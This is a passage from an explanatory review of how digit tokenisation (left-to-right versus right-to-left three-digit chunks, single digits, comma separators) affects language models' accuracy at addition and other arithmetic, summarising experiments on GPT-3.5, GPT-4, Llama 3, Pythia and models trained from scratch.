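The same rule may explain an odd result in Liu and Low's test. GPT-4 solved 94.1% of additions of two 16-digit numbers but only 9.4% of additions of a 16-digit and an 8-digit number. Liu and Low expected the sums with a shorter number to be easier, and suspected that GPT-4's tokens made the digits hard to match. The tokens of two 16-digit numbers line up, but splitting into groups of three leaves one digit over in a 16-digit number and two in an 8-digit number, so their tokens don't.

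This evidence is only suggestive, because the addends also differed in length. Adding numbers of 7, 8, 9 and 10 digits to a 16-digit number would separate the effect of misalignment from that of the difference in length. If misalignment were the cause, accuracy should be high for the 7-digit and 10-digit numbers, whose tokens line up with those of the 16-digit number, and low for the other two.

Llama 3.1's tokeniser caused a similar difficulty in *IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025), which adds a small calculator module to the model. The module had to read a number's digits from the model's internal values. At first, it stored numbers aligned on the right, with the units digit always in the same slot. Dietz and Klakow report that this caused significant problems, which disappeared when they aligned the numbers on the left.

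This is expected with L2R grouping. The second token always begins with the fourth digit from the left, so the module can find that digit regardless of the number's length, but finding the hundreds digit requires information about how many digits come after it.

Digits after a decimal point are an exception. The point separates them from the digits before it, so the tokeniser groups the decimals starting from the point. It splits the decimals in 0.14159 into 141|59 and those in 0.1415 into 141|5, and the first token is in thousandths both times. L2R grouping lines up decimals of any length, while simple R2L grouping would give 14|159 and 1|415, which don't line up.

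### How often an answer is longer than the addends

When two numbers of the same length have a sum that is one digit longer, left-to-right (L2R) grouping always misaligns the sum's three-digit chunks with those of the inputs, because the extra digit changes the remainder when the length is divided by three. Such sums are common.

The sum of two random *d*-digit numbers, neither starting with zero, has an extra digit about 60% of the time. Dividing both numbers by 10 to the power *d* − 1 puts each between 1 and 10, and the sum has an extra digit if the scaled numbers add up to at least 10. All possible pairs of scaled numbers form a square with sides of length 9 and an area of 81. The pairs that add up to less than 10 form a triangle in one corner, with two sides of length 8 and an area of 32. The remaining area is 49, so the probability is 49/81.

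This calculation treats the numbers as continuous, but it is accurate even for short ones. The exact figure is 60.0% for two-digit numbers and 60.4% for three-digit numbers. The share is lower if small leading digits are more common, as they are in many real datasets. If the numbers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 27% of the answers have an extra digit.

Misalignment is even more common when the addends can differ in length. Suppose each addend is equally likely to have seven, eight or nine digits. Their tokens line up only if the lengths are the same, which happens a third of the time. In about 60% of those cases, the answer has an extra digit and doesn't line up with the addends. Both addends and the answer therefore line up in about 13% of all sums.

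GPT-4 can solve misaligned sums. It solved 94.1% of Liu and Low's 16-digit problems, and if the numbers were uniformly random, about 60% of those problems were misaligned because their answers had 17 digits. GPT-3.5 had much more trouble with such sums in Singh and Strouse's comparison of L2R and R2L grouping within that model.

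## The 2024 test of grouping direction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse compared left-to-right (L2R) and right-to-left (R2L) grouping in the same trained models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits from the left, but commas in the usual places make them group from the right. With eight solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 solved 75.6% of addition problems written in plain digits and 97.8% of those written with commas. Most of the difference came from problems whose answers had more digits than either addend.

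### The comma method

OpenAI's customers can't change its models' tokeniser, but they can change how it splits a number by adding commas. The pre-tokenisation rule never puts digits and punctuation in the same token, so a comma always ends a chunk. GPT-3.5's tokeniser splits 8302080 into 830|208|0 but 8,302,080 into 8|,|302|,|080. The second version has the same digit chunks as R2L grouping, plus two tokens for the commas.

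Singh and Strouse used 90 random addition problems with addends of seven to nine digits. Numbers of these lengths split into three chunks whether they are grouped from the left or the right. Each prompt had one to eight solved examples, whose addends had the same lengths as those in the question. When the question had commas, so did the examples and their answers. They set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the most probable token.

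The table shows the results with eight examples, for the versions of both models that OpenAI released in March 2023.

| Model | Plain digits (L2R) | With commas (R2L) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% (68 of 90) | 97.8% (88 of 90) |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% (76 of 90) | 98.9% (89 of 90) |

On the 90 problems, GPT-3.5 made 22 errors without commas and 2 with them, while GPT-4 made 14 without commas and 1 with them. These gaps are much larger than a difference of two or three percentage points, which could be due to chance in a test this small.

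### Controls for other effects of the commas

Commas could also help for reasons unrelated to grouping, since they make a number look more familiar and add tokens. Singh and Strouse tested explanations like these by varying the prompt. The table shows one problem in each condition.

| Condition | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 8302080+3529456= | 11831536 |
| Commas | 8,302,080+3,529,456= | 11,831,536 |
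| Another separator | 8#302#080+3#529#456= | 11#831#536 |
| Commas placed from the left | 830,208,0+352,945,6= | 118,315,36 |
| Extra spaces | 8302080 + 3529456 = | 11831536 |
| Commas only in the answer | 8302080+3529456= | 11,831,536 |

**Other separators.** Separators like # also raised accuracy, even though GPT-3.5 had probably seen many long numbers with commas in training and hardly any written like 8#302#080. Buckley (2024), a software engineer at Google who later repeated the comma test, wrote that "any separator can do".

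More recent results suggest that the choice of separator does matter somewhat. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, gave newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 336 arithmetic problems in several number formats. Some models did at least as well with standard commas as with plain digits. Replacing the commas with thin spaces cut the odds of a correct answer by about 63% in a statistical analysis that combined several models and prompts. GPT-4o's tokeniser produces the same digit chunks with either separator, so grouping can't explain GPT-4o's part of that drop. The study also found that solved examples helped models a lot with unfamiliar formats. This may be why the # separator worked for Singh and Strouse, whose prompts always included examples in the same format as the question.

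**Commas placed from the left.** With commas, a number in this test has five tokens instead of three, which gives the model more steps to work on the sum. The form 830,208,0 adds the same two tokens but keeps the left-to-right (L2R) chunks, and it did not close the accuracy gap with right-to-left chunks. Its odd format could itself have lowered accuracy, but 8#302#080 is just as odd and did improve accuracy.

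Adding spaces around the plus and equals signs also adds tokens, without breaking up the numbers. This did not close the gap between the two grouping directions either, which is further evidence that the gain from commas does not come only from extra computation.

When only the answer had commas, the model read the problem in L2R chunks but wrote the answer in R2L chunks. It was much less accurate than when it first rewrote the whole problem with commas, so GPT-3.5 also needed the addends in R2L chunks. *Tokenization counts* differs on this point from *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), which attributes the effect of tokenisation mainly to the output, in small models trained from scratch on three-digit addition.

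Singh and Strouse also tried the reverse, with commas in the question and plain digits in the answers of the solved examples. After one example, GPT-3.5 used plain digits in only 13.3% of its answers and commas in the rest. After eight, it used plain digits in 98.9%, and its accuracy was lower than with fewer examples. Examples normally help, but these led the model to write its answers in L2R chunks.

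### Failure when the answer is longer

Most of the errors in the first test involved a length mismatch, meaning that the answer had more digits than either addend. To study these errors, Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 problems, 100 for each of 13 combinations of addend and answer lengths. Four of the combinations had a length mismatch:

- two seven-digit numbers with an eight-digit sum
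- two eight-digit numbers with a nine-digit sum
- a seven-digit number plus an eight-digit number, with a nine-digit sum
- the same lengths in the opposite order.

Without commas, GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of these 400 problems, even though the solved examples it was given had the same addend and answer lengths as the question. It made 425 errors on the full set, so about 58 were on the other 900 problems, where its accuracy was about 94%.

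With commas, GPT-3.5 made 25 errors across all 1,300 problems. Even if every error had been on a length mismatch problem, its accuracy on those problems would have been almost 94%. An extra leading digit therefore caused trouble only when the digits were in L2R chunks.

Length mismatch can explain most of the gap in the first test. If its 90 problems were divided equally among the nine ordered combinations of addend lengths, 30 would have addends of equal length, and about 60% of those would have an answer longer than the addends. Adding the few such cases with unequal addends gives about 21 length mismatch problems. If GPT-3.5 failed on 92% of these and 6% of the rest, it would make about 23 errors, close to the 22 it actually made.

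The number of carries in a problem did not predict whether GPT-3.5 would fail. Since each carry is another chance to make a mistake, this result is easier to explain if the difficulty lies in where the chunks begin and end than if it lies in the arithmetic.

### The fourth digit

GPT-3.5's errors on length mismatch problems nearly all followed the same pattern. It answered 33 of the 400 problems correctly. In 365 of the 367 wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, which is the first digit of the second token, was wrong.

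GPT-3.5 seems to have been guessing this digit. Singh and Strouse estimated the entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, from the five most probable tokens that OpenAI's software returns at each step. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 2.3 if ten tokens share it equally. On these problems it averaged at least 2.07 when the answer was wrong and almost the same when it was right, so GPT-3.5 was apparently no more certain of its correct answers than of its wrong ones.

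Choosing among ten digits at random would give the correct one 10% of the time, close to the measured 8.25%. But wrong digits close to the correct one were more common than distant ones, so the choices were not completely random. Singh and Strouse suggest that the model may have computed the last two digits of the second token but chosen the first almost at random.

They also checked whether GPT-3.5 was just choosing common tokens. They had no access to its training data, so they estimated each token's frequency from how early BPE had created it. Of the ten tokens that differ only in the guessed digit, GPT-3.5 chose the most common about 16% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. Frequency may have had a small effect, but it doesn't explain the pattern.

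### A possible explanation

The problem 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows why the fourth digit might be difficult. The table shows the addition chunk by chunk, with carries moving from right to left.

| | First chunk | Second chunk | Third chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8302080 | 830 | 208 | 0 |
| 3529456 | 352 | 945 | 6 |
| Sum of each column after carries | 1183 | 153 | 6 |
| 11831536 in L2R tokens | 118 | 315 | 36 |

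The first chunks add up to 1182, and a carry from the second column makes this 1183. The answer's first token can hold only three of these digits, 118. The last digit, 3, goes into the second token, followed by the 15 from 153.

If GPT-3.5 calculated each token of the answer mainly from the addends' tokens in the same position, it could get 118 from the first pair and 15 from the second, but not the digit that belongs in front of the 15. With R2L chunks, the answer is 11|831|536, and only ordinary carries move from one token to another.

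This is only one interpretation of the errors. Singh and Strouse leave the mechanism open, and two facts suggest it is more complicated. First, the seventh digit also moves to another token. In the example, it is the 3 in 36, which comes from the end of 153. By the same reasoning, it should also be hard to get right, but the pattern Singh and Strouse describe concerns only the fourth digit.

The second is that GPT-3.5 could usually add numbers whose own chunks did not line up. In 600 of the 1,300 problems, the addends had different lengths and the answer was as long as the longer one. An example of this kind is 83020801 + 3529456 = 86550257:

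| Number | L2R tokens |
|---|---|
| 83020801 | 830 208 01 |
| 3529456 | 352 945 6 |
| 86550257 | 865 502 57 |

To get 865, the model has to add 35 to 830, but the first token of the shorter number is 352, and the 2 lines up with the second token of the longer number. GPT-3.5 made at most about 60 errors on the 600 problems, an accuracy of at least about 90%, so it could evidently combine digits from different tokens when reading the shorter number.

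The failures therefore depended on whether the answer's chunks lined up with those of the longer addend. Perhaps GPT-3.5 used the longer addend as a template for the answer, which would work unless a final carry added a digit. The existing tests can't confirm this.

These results also weaken one explanation of Liu and Low's finding that GPT-4 was poor at adding 8-digit numbers to 16-digit ones. The addends in those problems did not line up, but the answers almost always had 16 digits, like the longer addend. GPT-3.5 did well on shorter problems of this type. GPT-4's difficulty may have come more from the eight-digit difference in length, which was much larger than any in Singh and Strouse's test.

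### Off-by-one errors at the ends of tokens

In nearly all the remaining errors, a digit was off by one, usually the last digit of a token. This was true of 24 of GPT-3.5's 25 errors with commas, and of 53 of its roughly 58 errors without commas when the answer was as long as the longer addend.

GPT-3.5's entropy was much lower here than for the fourth digit. It was about 0.45, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. In all 53 errors without commas, the correct token was the second most likely. When GPT-3.5 answered such problems correctly, its entropy was about 0.03.

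The last digit of a token receives any carry from the next token, so a missed or unneeded carry would make that digit off by one. Singh and Strouse did not test this explanation, but a later experiment with Llama 3 supports it.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on additions of six-digit numbers, such as 111382 + 111634 = 223016. The model writes 223 first, and the last digit of that token depends on a carry. The hundreds column adds up to 9, so it produces a carry only because it receives one from the tens column. Llama 3 was much less accurate on this digit in such problems than in problems where the hundreds column produced a carry by itself. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the model looks only one digit ahead. They found the same weakness in Mistral and Gemma, which use single-digit tokens, so three-digit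 chunks determine where the weakness appears but don't cause it.

GPT-3.5 must usually have used more than the next column of digits to determine the carry. A model that used only the next column could not determine the carry when that column added up to 9, which happens one time in ten, and it would be wrong in half of those cases. Each answer has two boundaries between chunks, so such a model would fail on about 10% of problems. GPT-3.5 failed on only 2% when the numbers had commas.

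### Restating the problem with commas

Singh and Strouse also found that a model could regroup the digits itself. The question contained plain digits, but the solved examples rewrote each problem with commas before answering. Given 8302080+3529456=, the model would write 8,302,080+3,529,456=11,831,536. This recovered the accuracy lost with left-to-right chunks.

Because rewriting a problem in any format gives the model more steps, Singh and Strouse also had it repeat the problem in plain digits for comparison. They concluded that models can convert one grouping into the other but do not do so internally while calculating an answer.

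To convert 830|208|0 into 8|302|080, the model has to move digits between tokens. For example, it has to build 302 from the last two digits of 830 and the first digit of 208. This resembles the step that seems to go wrong in the fourth digit of a sum. GPT-3.5 could do the conversion when it only had to copy digits, but not when it also had to add.

GPT-3.5 needed only a few examples to do this rewriting, while GPT-2 needed thousands of training problems to learn a similar step in Muffo and colleagues' experiment. The drawback is that restating two seven-digit addends adds about 12 tokens to the output, while the answer itself has three in plain digits and five with commas. If the user can put commas in the question, the model doesn't need to restate the numbers.

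### Later versions of the models

In January 2024, Singh and Strouse repeated the test on newer versions of the models, again with eight examples. Here, the "June" and "November" versions are the ones OpenAI released in those months of 2023.

| Model | Gap between plain digits and commas |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June and November | As large as in March |
| GPT-4, June | Smaller than in March, but still present |
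| GPT-4 Turbo, November | Larger again than in GPT-4's June version |

Length mismatch remained the main cause of errors with plain digits. Its effect was strong in the newer GPT-3.5, weaker in GPT-4, and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo.

Singh and Strouse think larger models can better overcome the disadvantage of L2R chunks. GPT-4 is probably larger than GPT-3.5, and they assume GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI has not published these sizes, so the explanation is hard to check. Size is probably not the only factor, because GPT-4's gap also shrank between March and June, when OpenAI updated the model under the same name. The corresponding update to GPT-3.5 made no improvement.

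Newer OpenAI models still show some effect of number length. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5 added more accurately when the number of digits in each addend was a multiple of three.

### Models from other companies

In July 2024, Buckley ran a similar test with eight examples and 300 problems per model, including models from Meta and Anthropic. The addends were random numbers from one million to just under one billion. Buckley also gave some models addends of 18 to 20 digits. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

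| Model | 7–9 digits, plain | 7–9 digits, commas | 18–20 digits, plain | 18–20 digits, commas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.3 | 97 | 35.3 | 85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68 | 98 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 90.6 | 100 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 98.3 | 89.7 | 96.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 28.3 | 100 | 0.3 | 72.7 |

The mix of problems may explain why GPT-3.5's accuracy with plain digits was much lower here than in Singh and Strouse's first test. If every number in the range was equally likely, 90% of the addends had nine digits, and about half of the answers were longer than both addends. A model that failed on all of those problems and solved the rest would score about 50%, and GPT-3.5 scored 50.3%. Llama 3 scored 68%, so it must have solved some of them.

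A model's score on long addition can therefore depend heavily on which problems the test includes. GPT-3.5 scored 75.6% on one test and 50.3% on another, perhaps because it had the same weakness in both but the tests contained different shares of length mismatch problems.

Claude 2.1 improved most, but it normally splits numbers irregularly. Adding commas made its chunks regular and also aligned them from the right, so its results don't isolate the effect of direction.

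Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also improved, from 92% to 100%. Buckley lists it as using L2R chunks, which is doubtful because Bie and colleagues found strong evidence that the later Gemini 2.5 uses single-digit tokens. If Gemini 1.5 Pro did too, commas must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making place values easier to find.

### Limits of the evidence

Commas could have helped GPT-3.5 by marking the thousands and millions, as would any separator placed every three digits from the right. The comma method therefore can't fully separate the effect of regrouping digits from the effect of marking place values. Changing the tokeniser avoids this problem because it regroups digits without adding separators. Hugging Face did this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and raised its average addition accuracy from 69.9% to 79.1%.

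Comparing the plain-digit problems with each other gives stronger evidence that alignment matters. GPT-3.5 solved about 94% of the problems without a length mismatch and 8.25% of those with one. Neither group contained commas, so the difference can't be explained by familiarity with commas or by the extra tokens they add. The difficulty of the sums can't explain it either, because the model solved nearly all of them when they were written with commas.

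Singh and Strouse tested only the addition of two whole numbers, so their results may not apply to other kinds of arithmetic. OpenAI has not published the training data for any of the models they tested. If that data contained many more long numbers with commas than without, GPT-3.5 would have trained more on R2L chunks, which could account for some of its advantage with commas. The exact results are also hard to reproduce because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, and OpenAI has withdrawn the March version of GPT-4.

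All these tests used models that had already learned arithmetic with one tokeniser. They show that GPT-3.5 adds better when its input has R2L chunks, but not how well it would add if it had been trained on such chunks, or on single digits. Singh and Strouse proposed testing this by training the same model on the same data with different number tokenisers, but considered it too expensive for university researchers. They also noted that a fair comparison would be hard, because if each model trained on the same number of tokens, the one with longer chunks would be trained on more data.

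## Training the same model with different number tokenisers

Three studies trained otherwise identical models with different number tokenisers, the kind of experiment that Singh and Strouse proposed. The models had 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In all three studies, models trained from scratch with single digits did best overall, and models that used three-digit chunks did clearly worse.

### Why comparing finished models isn't enough

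Finished models differ in much more than their tokenisers, and easy tests no longer separate them. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives these percentages of correct answers on simple problems:

| Model | Number tokens | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Multi-digit | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3 70B | Multi-digit | 100 | 100 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Multi-digit | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Single-digit | 98.5 | 99.5 |

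Gemma 2 scores lowest on addition, but by at most 1.5 points, and any difference between it and the other models could be the cause.

Harder problems widen the gap between tokenisers' scores, but which tokeniser does better can then depend on how the problem is worded. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested a model with multi-digit tokens and one with single-digit tokens on multiplication. Asked directly for the product of two three-digit numbers, the multi-digit model was right 79.0% of the time and the single-digit model 30.7%. On word problems that required the same kind of multiplication, the scores were 8.1% and 22.4%. The researchers conclude that single digits consistently do better, but their results support this only for the word problems.

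*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* examines 120 papers on mathematical and numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. It concludes that researchers widely overlook how number tokens affect comparisons between models.

### What counts as a fair comparison

Training from scratch removes most of these differences, but researchers still have to decide what to keep equal. Suppose the training data consist of sums of two nine-digit numbers with ten-digit answers. With single-digit tokens, each problem takes 30 tokens, including the plus and equals signs. With three-digit tokens, it takes 12.

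If both models train on 30 million tokens, the chunk model has an advantage because it trains on 2.5 million problems, compared with a million for the single-digit model. If both train on a million problems instead, the single-digit model has the advantage because it processes 2.5 times as many tokens and so gets more computation. The difference is much smaller for ordinary text, which contains few long numbers.

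A larger vocabulary also complicates the comparison by adding parameters, though number tokens add few. In a model with 1.45 billion parameters and 2,048 values per row of the embedding table, the 1,100 extra tokens for three-digit chunks add about 2.3 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the total.

The problem is much larger when researchers use complete tokenisers from existing models. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 78,000 more entries than GPT-2's, mostly for pieces of words, and these would add 160 million parameters to the same model. Hugging Face, in a post announcing its own study, pointed out that earlier comparisons often ignored this difference, which favoured models with larger vocabularies.

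### Hugging Face's comparison on general text

Hugging Face trained models on a mixture of web text, mathematics and code, using about 120 billion tokens for each. It used GPT-2's tokeniser, which splits numbers by pure BPE; Llama 3's, which splits them into three-digit chunks; and one from DeepSeek, which splits them into single digits. It also made right-to-left (R2L) versions of the first two by adding a rule that groups digits in threes from the right.

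Hugging Face kept all the models at about 1.45 billion parameters by giving those with larger vocabularies fewer layers. Layers are the successive stages of computation that a model applies to each token.

The test contained addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems with whole numbers and decimals, and some of the numbers had commas. Each prompt included five solved examples. Differences in format, such as 127.60 instead of 127.6, did not count as errors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

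| Digits | Pure BPE | Three-digit, L2R | Three-digit, R2L | Single-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 75 | 76 |
| 2 | 37 | 43 | 46 | 44 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 14 |

Single-digit tokenisation does much better than three-digit grouping once numbers have three or more digits. At three digits, the more likely cause is the number of possible combinations, which rises from about 10,000 pairs of two-digit numbers to about a million pairs of three-digit numbers. Misalignment can't be the main reason at that length, because a three-digit whole number is a single token under both left-to-right and right-to-left grouping.

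R2L grouping did better than L2R at every length, though by a much smaller margin. This is the most controlled comparison in the study, because the two models had the same vocabulary and number of layers. Hugging Face found that most of the improvements were significant, but the one for multiplication was not. That exception is plausible, since each part of a product depends on several pairs of chunks, so most of the calculation remains after the two numbers are lined up by place value.

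The model trained with L2R chunks scored only one point higher than the one trained with pure BPE on numbers with three or more digits, so making the splits regular did little by itself. Grouping digits from the right also did little for pure BPE. BPE still splits any group that has no token of its own, and Hugging Face suggests that this inconsistency cancels the benefit.

The other comparisons don't isolate the effect of number splitting as well, because the three original tokenisers also split words differently. The models with Llama 3's tokeniser had the largest vocabulary and therefore the fewest layers, which may have hurt their performance. But the number of layers can't explain the whole ranking, because the pure BPE models had the smallest vocabulary and the most layers, yet did worst. The equal token budget doesn't explain why the single-digit models did best either. If anything,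 it put them at a disadvantage, because they use more tokens for the same numbers.

### How much could be chance?

Two models with the same tokeniser and training data can get different scores, because training starts from random values. To measure this variation, Hugging Face picked pure BPE, the tokeniser whose scores varied most, and trained three more models with it from different random values. It calculated the standard deviation for each task and assumed that the other tokenisers' scores would vary no more.

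Four runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, and the other tokenisers could vary more. L2R and R2L grouping produce the same tokens for one-digit whole numbers, yet those two models differ by three points on the shortest problems. A two-point gap between them at four or five digits is therefore weak evidence by itself, although scores close to zero usually vary less. Single digits beat R2L chunks by 9 to 15 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

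### Smaller differences on word problems

Hugging Face also tested the models on MAWPS and SVAMP, two sets of word problems that need only a few simple operations. It chose easy problems because models of this size solve too few of the usual, harder ones for a useful comparison.

Scores differed less between tokenisers on these word problems, though single digits and three-digit chunks generally still did better than pure BPE. The problems mostly contain short numbers, for which the schemes also differed least in the arithmetic test. They also require the model to work out which operation to use, which depends little on how numbers are tokenised.

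### Models trained only on arithmetic

In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained each model only on problems from a single arithmetic task, with up to ten million problems for each length of number. The models used the Llama 3.1 architecture and had 0.1, 0.9 or 3 billion parameters.

One experiment used chunks of one, two and three digits, all aligned by place value. This alignment removes the disadvantage of left-to-right grouping, so any remaining difference must come from chunk size.

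Yang and colleagues trained the 0.9-billion-parameter models on numbers with one to eight digits, then tested them on those lengths and longer ones by having them add whole numbers, add decimals and multiply whole numbers. Single-digit tokens gave the best results within the trained lengths, and their lead was larger on longer numbers. Three-digit tokens did poorly throughout. Two-digit tokens were about as good as single-digit tokens for adding whole numbers of the trained lengths, but worse for adding longer ones.

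Yang and colleagues also checked how many digits of each answer were right and how far its length was from the correct length. Models that used single-digit tokens did better on both measures than models that used larger chunks.

The largest models learned addition with numbers of up to 40 digits. Those using two-digit chunks now matched those using single digits, both within the trained lengths and beyond them. Those using three-digit chunks still did worse, but for the first time they had some success with numbers longer than those in training.

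Yang and colleagues conclude that larger models handle larger chunks of digits better. That may be right, but the 3-billion-parameter models also trained on much longer numbers than the smaller models. Training a 0.9-billion-parameter model on 40-digit numbers would show how much of the improvement came from size.

Three-digit chunks may again have done poorly partly because there are so many possible pairs of them. By a rough count, each pair of three-digit chunks appeared in the same column only a few dozen times in the eight-digit training data, compared with about two million times for each pair of single digits.

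### Random splits

Yang and colleagues also tried splitting numbers at random into chunks of at most two or three digits, so the same number could be split in several ways. Earlier work had found that splitting words at random could help with reasoning.

On numbers longer than those in training, random splits did better than fixed chunks with the same maximum chunk length, but worse than single digits. On numbers of the lengths seen in training, random splits did better than fixed chunks when the maximum was three digits, and slightly worse when it was two.

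Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for why these models did better with a random mixture of short and long chunks than with regular three-digit chunks. Random cutting produces many short chunks, which are easier to learn than a full set of three-digit tokens. The variation may also keep a model from relying on patterns that hold only for the lengths in its training data.

### Base 10, base 100 and base 1,000

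Zhou, Wang and colleagues found that Pythia models already trained on text added about equally well in base 10, base 100 and base 1,000, which use one, two and three digits per token. They also trained the same models from random starting values, with no text. In their examples, the two- and three-digit groups start from the right, so the tokens line up by place value here too.

The models came in five sizes, and each learned either addition or multiplication from a set of between 8,192 and 524,288 problems. The two numbers in a problem had one to ten digits each, and every combination of lengths appeared about equally often, except where there were too few different problems.

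Addition was easy enough to compare exact answers, but multiplication wasn't. One model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on the largest set, solved 90.9% of additions of two ten-digit numbers but only 1.8% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers. The researchers therefore gave partial credit as well, with a measure called normalised edit similarity:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer number)

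The edit distance is the smallest number of single-digit insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the correct answer is 12580 and the model writes 12680, one of five digits needs replacing, so the similarity is 0.8.

Models trained from scratch needed fewer examples to reach the same performance with single-digit tokens than with larger bases, in both operations. This advantage did not shrink as the models grew. Scores for addition levelled off with more training data. In multiplication, the lead of single-digit tokens grew with more data, and they stayed ahead even in models already trained on text.

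Zhou and colleagues attribute this to single digits appearing far more often in the training data than any one larger group. They also argue in favour of single digits on the grounds that pretraining on multi-digit tokens didn't give the larger bases an advantage. That argument is weaker than it seems, because Pythia's tokeniser splits numbers irregularly, so regular groups of two or three digits were also new to the model.

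### Numbers with more tokens than in training

Larger chunks had one advantage in this study, which appeared when Zhou and colleagues tested models on numbers with 11 or more digits. These models had been trained first on text and then on numbers with up to ten digits.

The single-digit model often ignored the extra digit. For 83186863480 + 3, it dropped the final 0 and answered 8318686351, which is 8318686348 + 3. For 39682995318 + 2, it dropped the final 8 but still carried the 1 from 8 + 2, and answered 3968299534, which is 3968299531 + 2 + 1.

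In base 1,000, an 11-digit number has four tokens, the same as a 10-digit number. The base-1,000 model reached 90% accuracy when it added 11-digit numbers to numbers with one to eight digits. Its accuracy fell to 0% once either number had five tokens. The model was therefore limited by the number of tokens, and three-digit tokens fit more digits within that limit.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite for longer numbers, where single-digit tokens had their largest lead. But their smaller models with three-digit tokens were already weak at the lengths they were trained on, so they had little skill to carry over to longer numbers. The Pythia models that could generalise to 11 digits had also been trained on text first. Models that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch were worse at aligning the tokens in numbers of unfamiliar lengths.

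### How the three designs compare

| | Hugging Face | Yang and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.45 billion | 0.1 to 3 billion | 70 million to 12 billion |
| Training data | About 120 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code | Up to 10 million problems per length | 8,192 to 524,288 problems |
| Kept equal | Tokens and parameters | Number of problems | Number of problems |
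| Three-digit grouping | L2R and R2L | Aligned by place value | R2L |
| Pure BPE included | Yes | No | No |

The studies fixed either the number of training tokens, which favours chunks, or the number of training problems, which favours single digits. Zhou and colleagues also packed their problems into sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the same problems would have given the single-digit models more training steps. Single-digit models did better under both kinds of budget, so the choice of budget probably didn't decide the result.

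The difference in computation may still have affected the size of the gap. Training the three-digit models on 2.5 times as many problems would equalise the computation and show whether they catch up. The two studies that trained only on arithmetic did not test this.

The two studies also disagree about whether larger models reduce the disadvantage of chunks. Yang and colleagues found a smaller gap at 3 billion parameters, while Zhou and colleagues found no narrowing up to 12 billion. The amount of training data could explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues used half a million problems, which contain too few examples of most pairs of three-digit groups, whatever the model's size. Yang and colleagues used many times more.

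Training settings are another possible cause. Zhou and colleagues used the same settings for all three bases at each model size, and some of their training runs seemed to collapse. They acknowledge that each combination of base and model might need its own settings.

### What low accuracy leaves open

The low absolute scores limit how far these results apply to the models people use. Hugging Face's best model solved only 14% of five-digit problems across the four operations, while fully trained models such as Llama 3 8B solve simple additions almost perfectly. Meta trained even the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 on a trillion tokens, more than eight times as many as Hugging Face used.

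The single-digit model's lead of 26% to 11% shows that it learned faster, but not how accurate each model would become with more training. In the T5 experiments of Nogueira and colleagues, a model that split numbers into irregular chunks reached 97.9% in addition once it had enough examples. With more training, the single-digit lead in addition may also disappear. Multiplication may be different, since the gap in the Pythia study grew with more data.

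All three studies also changed how numbers were split in the question and the answer at the same time, so the advantage of single digits may come from writing the answer one digit at a time rather than from reading the question more easily.

### Later experiments

Researchers who returned to this comparison in 2025 and 2026 used small models. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on ordinary text and 30 million examples of each numerical task. When the models learned several tasks together, including addition, multiplication, division and sorting, single-digit tokenisation consistently outperformed three-digit chunks, though it also used the most tokens.

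The same study tested BitTokens, a scheme that encodes each number as a single token. The token's embedding contains the number's bits in floating-point format, and the model predicts each bit of the answer separately. Models using BitTokens did better than those using single-digit tokens when trained on several tasks together, and were almost perfect at comparing numbers and at basic arithmetic.

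Putting many digits into one token is therefore not harmful in itself. A model has to learn which digits an ordinary three-digit token stands for, while a BitToken contains that information from the start. Models using single-digit tokens still did better at calculating the mean of several numbers. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that writing an answer in several steps helps when the calculation has several steps.

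Ordinary tokens with more than three digits seem to be harder still. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition, either splitting each number into two three-digit tokens or giving most numbers a single token. The classifiers that had found remainders in the embeddings of finished models also worked on the three-digit tokens, but not on the six-digit ones.

Meister's design avoids part of the budget problem. She trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with 46 tokeniser configurations, and gave all her own tokenisers a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. Some grouped digits from the left and others from the right. She tested the models on grammar, code, word problems and text prediction, but not separately on arithmetic, and she warns that some abilities may not appear in models this small.

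Her results show how much chance can affect scores. She retrained five configurations several times with different random starting points. On one programming test, the standard deviation between such runs was 6.4 percentage points, larger than any gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. Scores on Hugging Face's arithmetic test may vary less, but this variation is a reason for caution about small differences between single runs.

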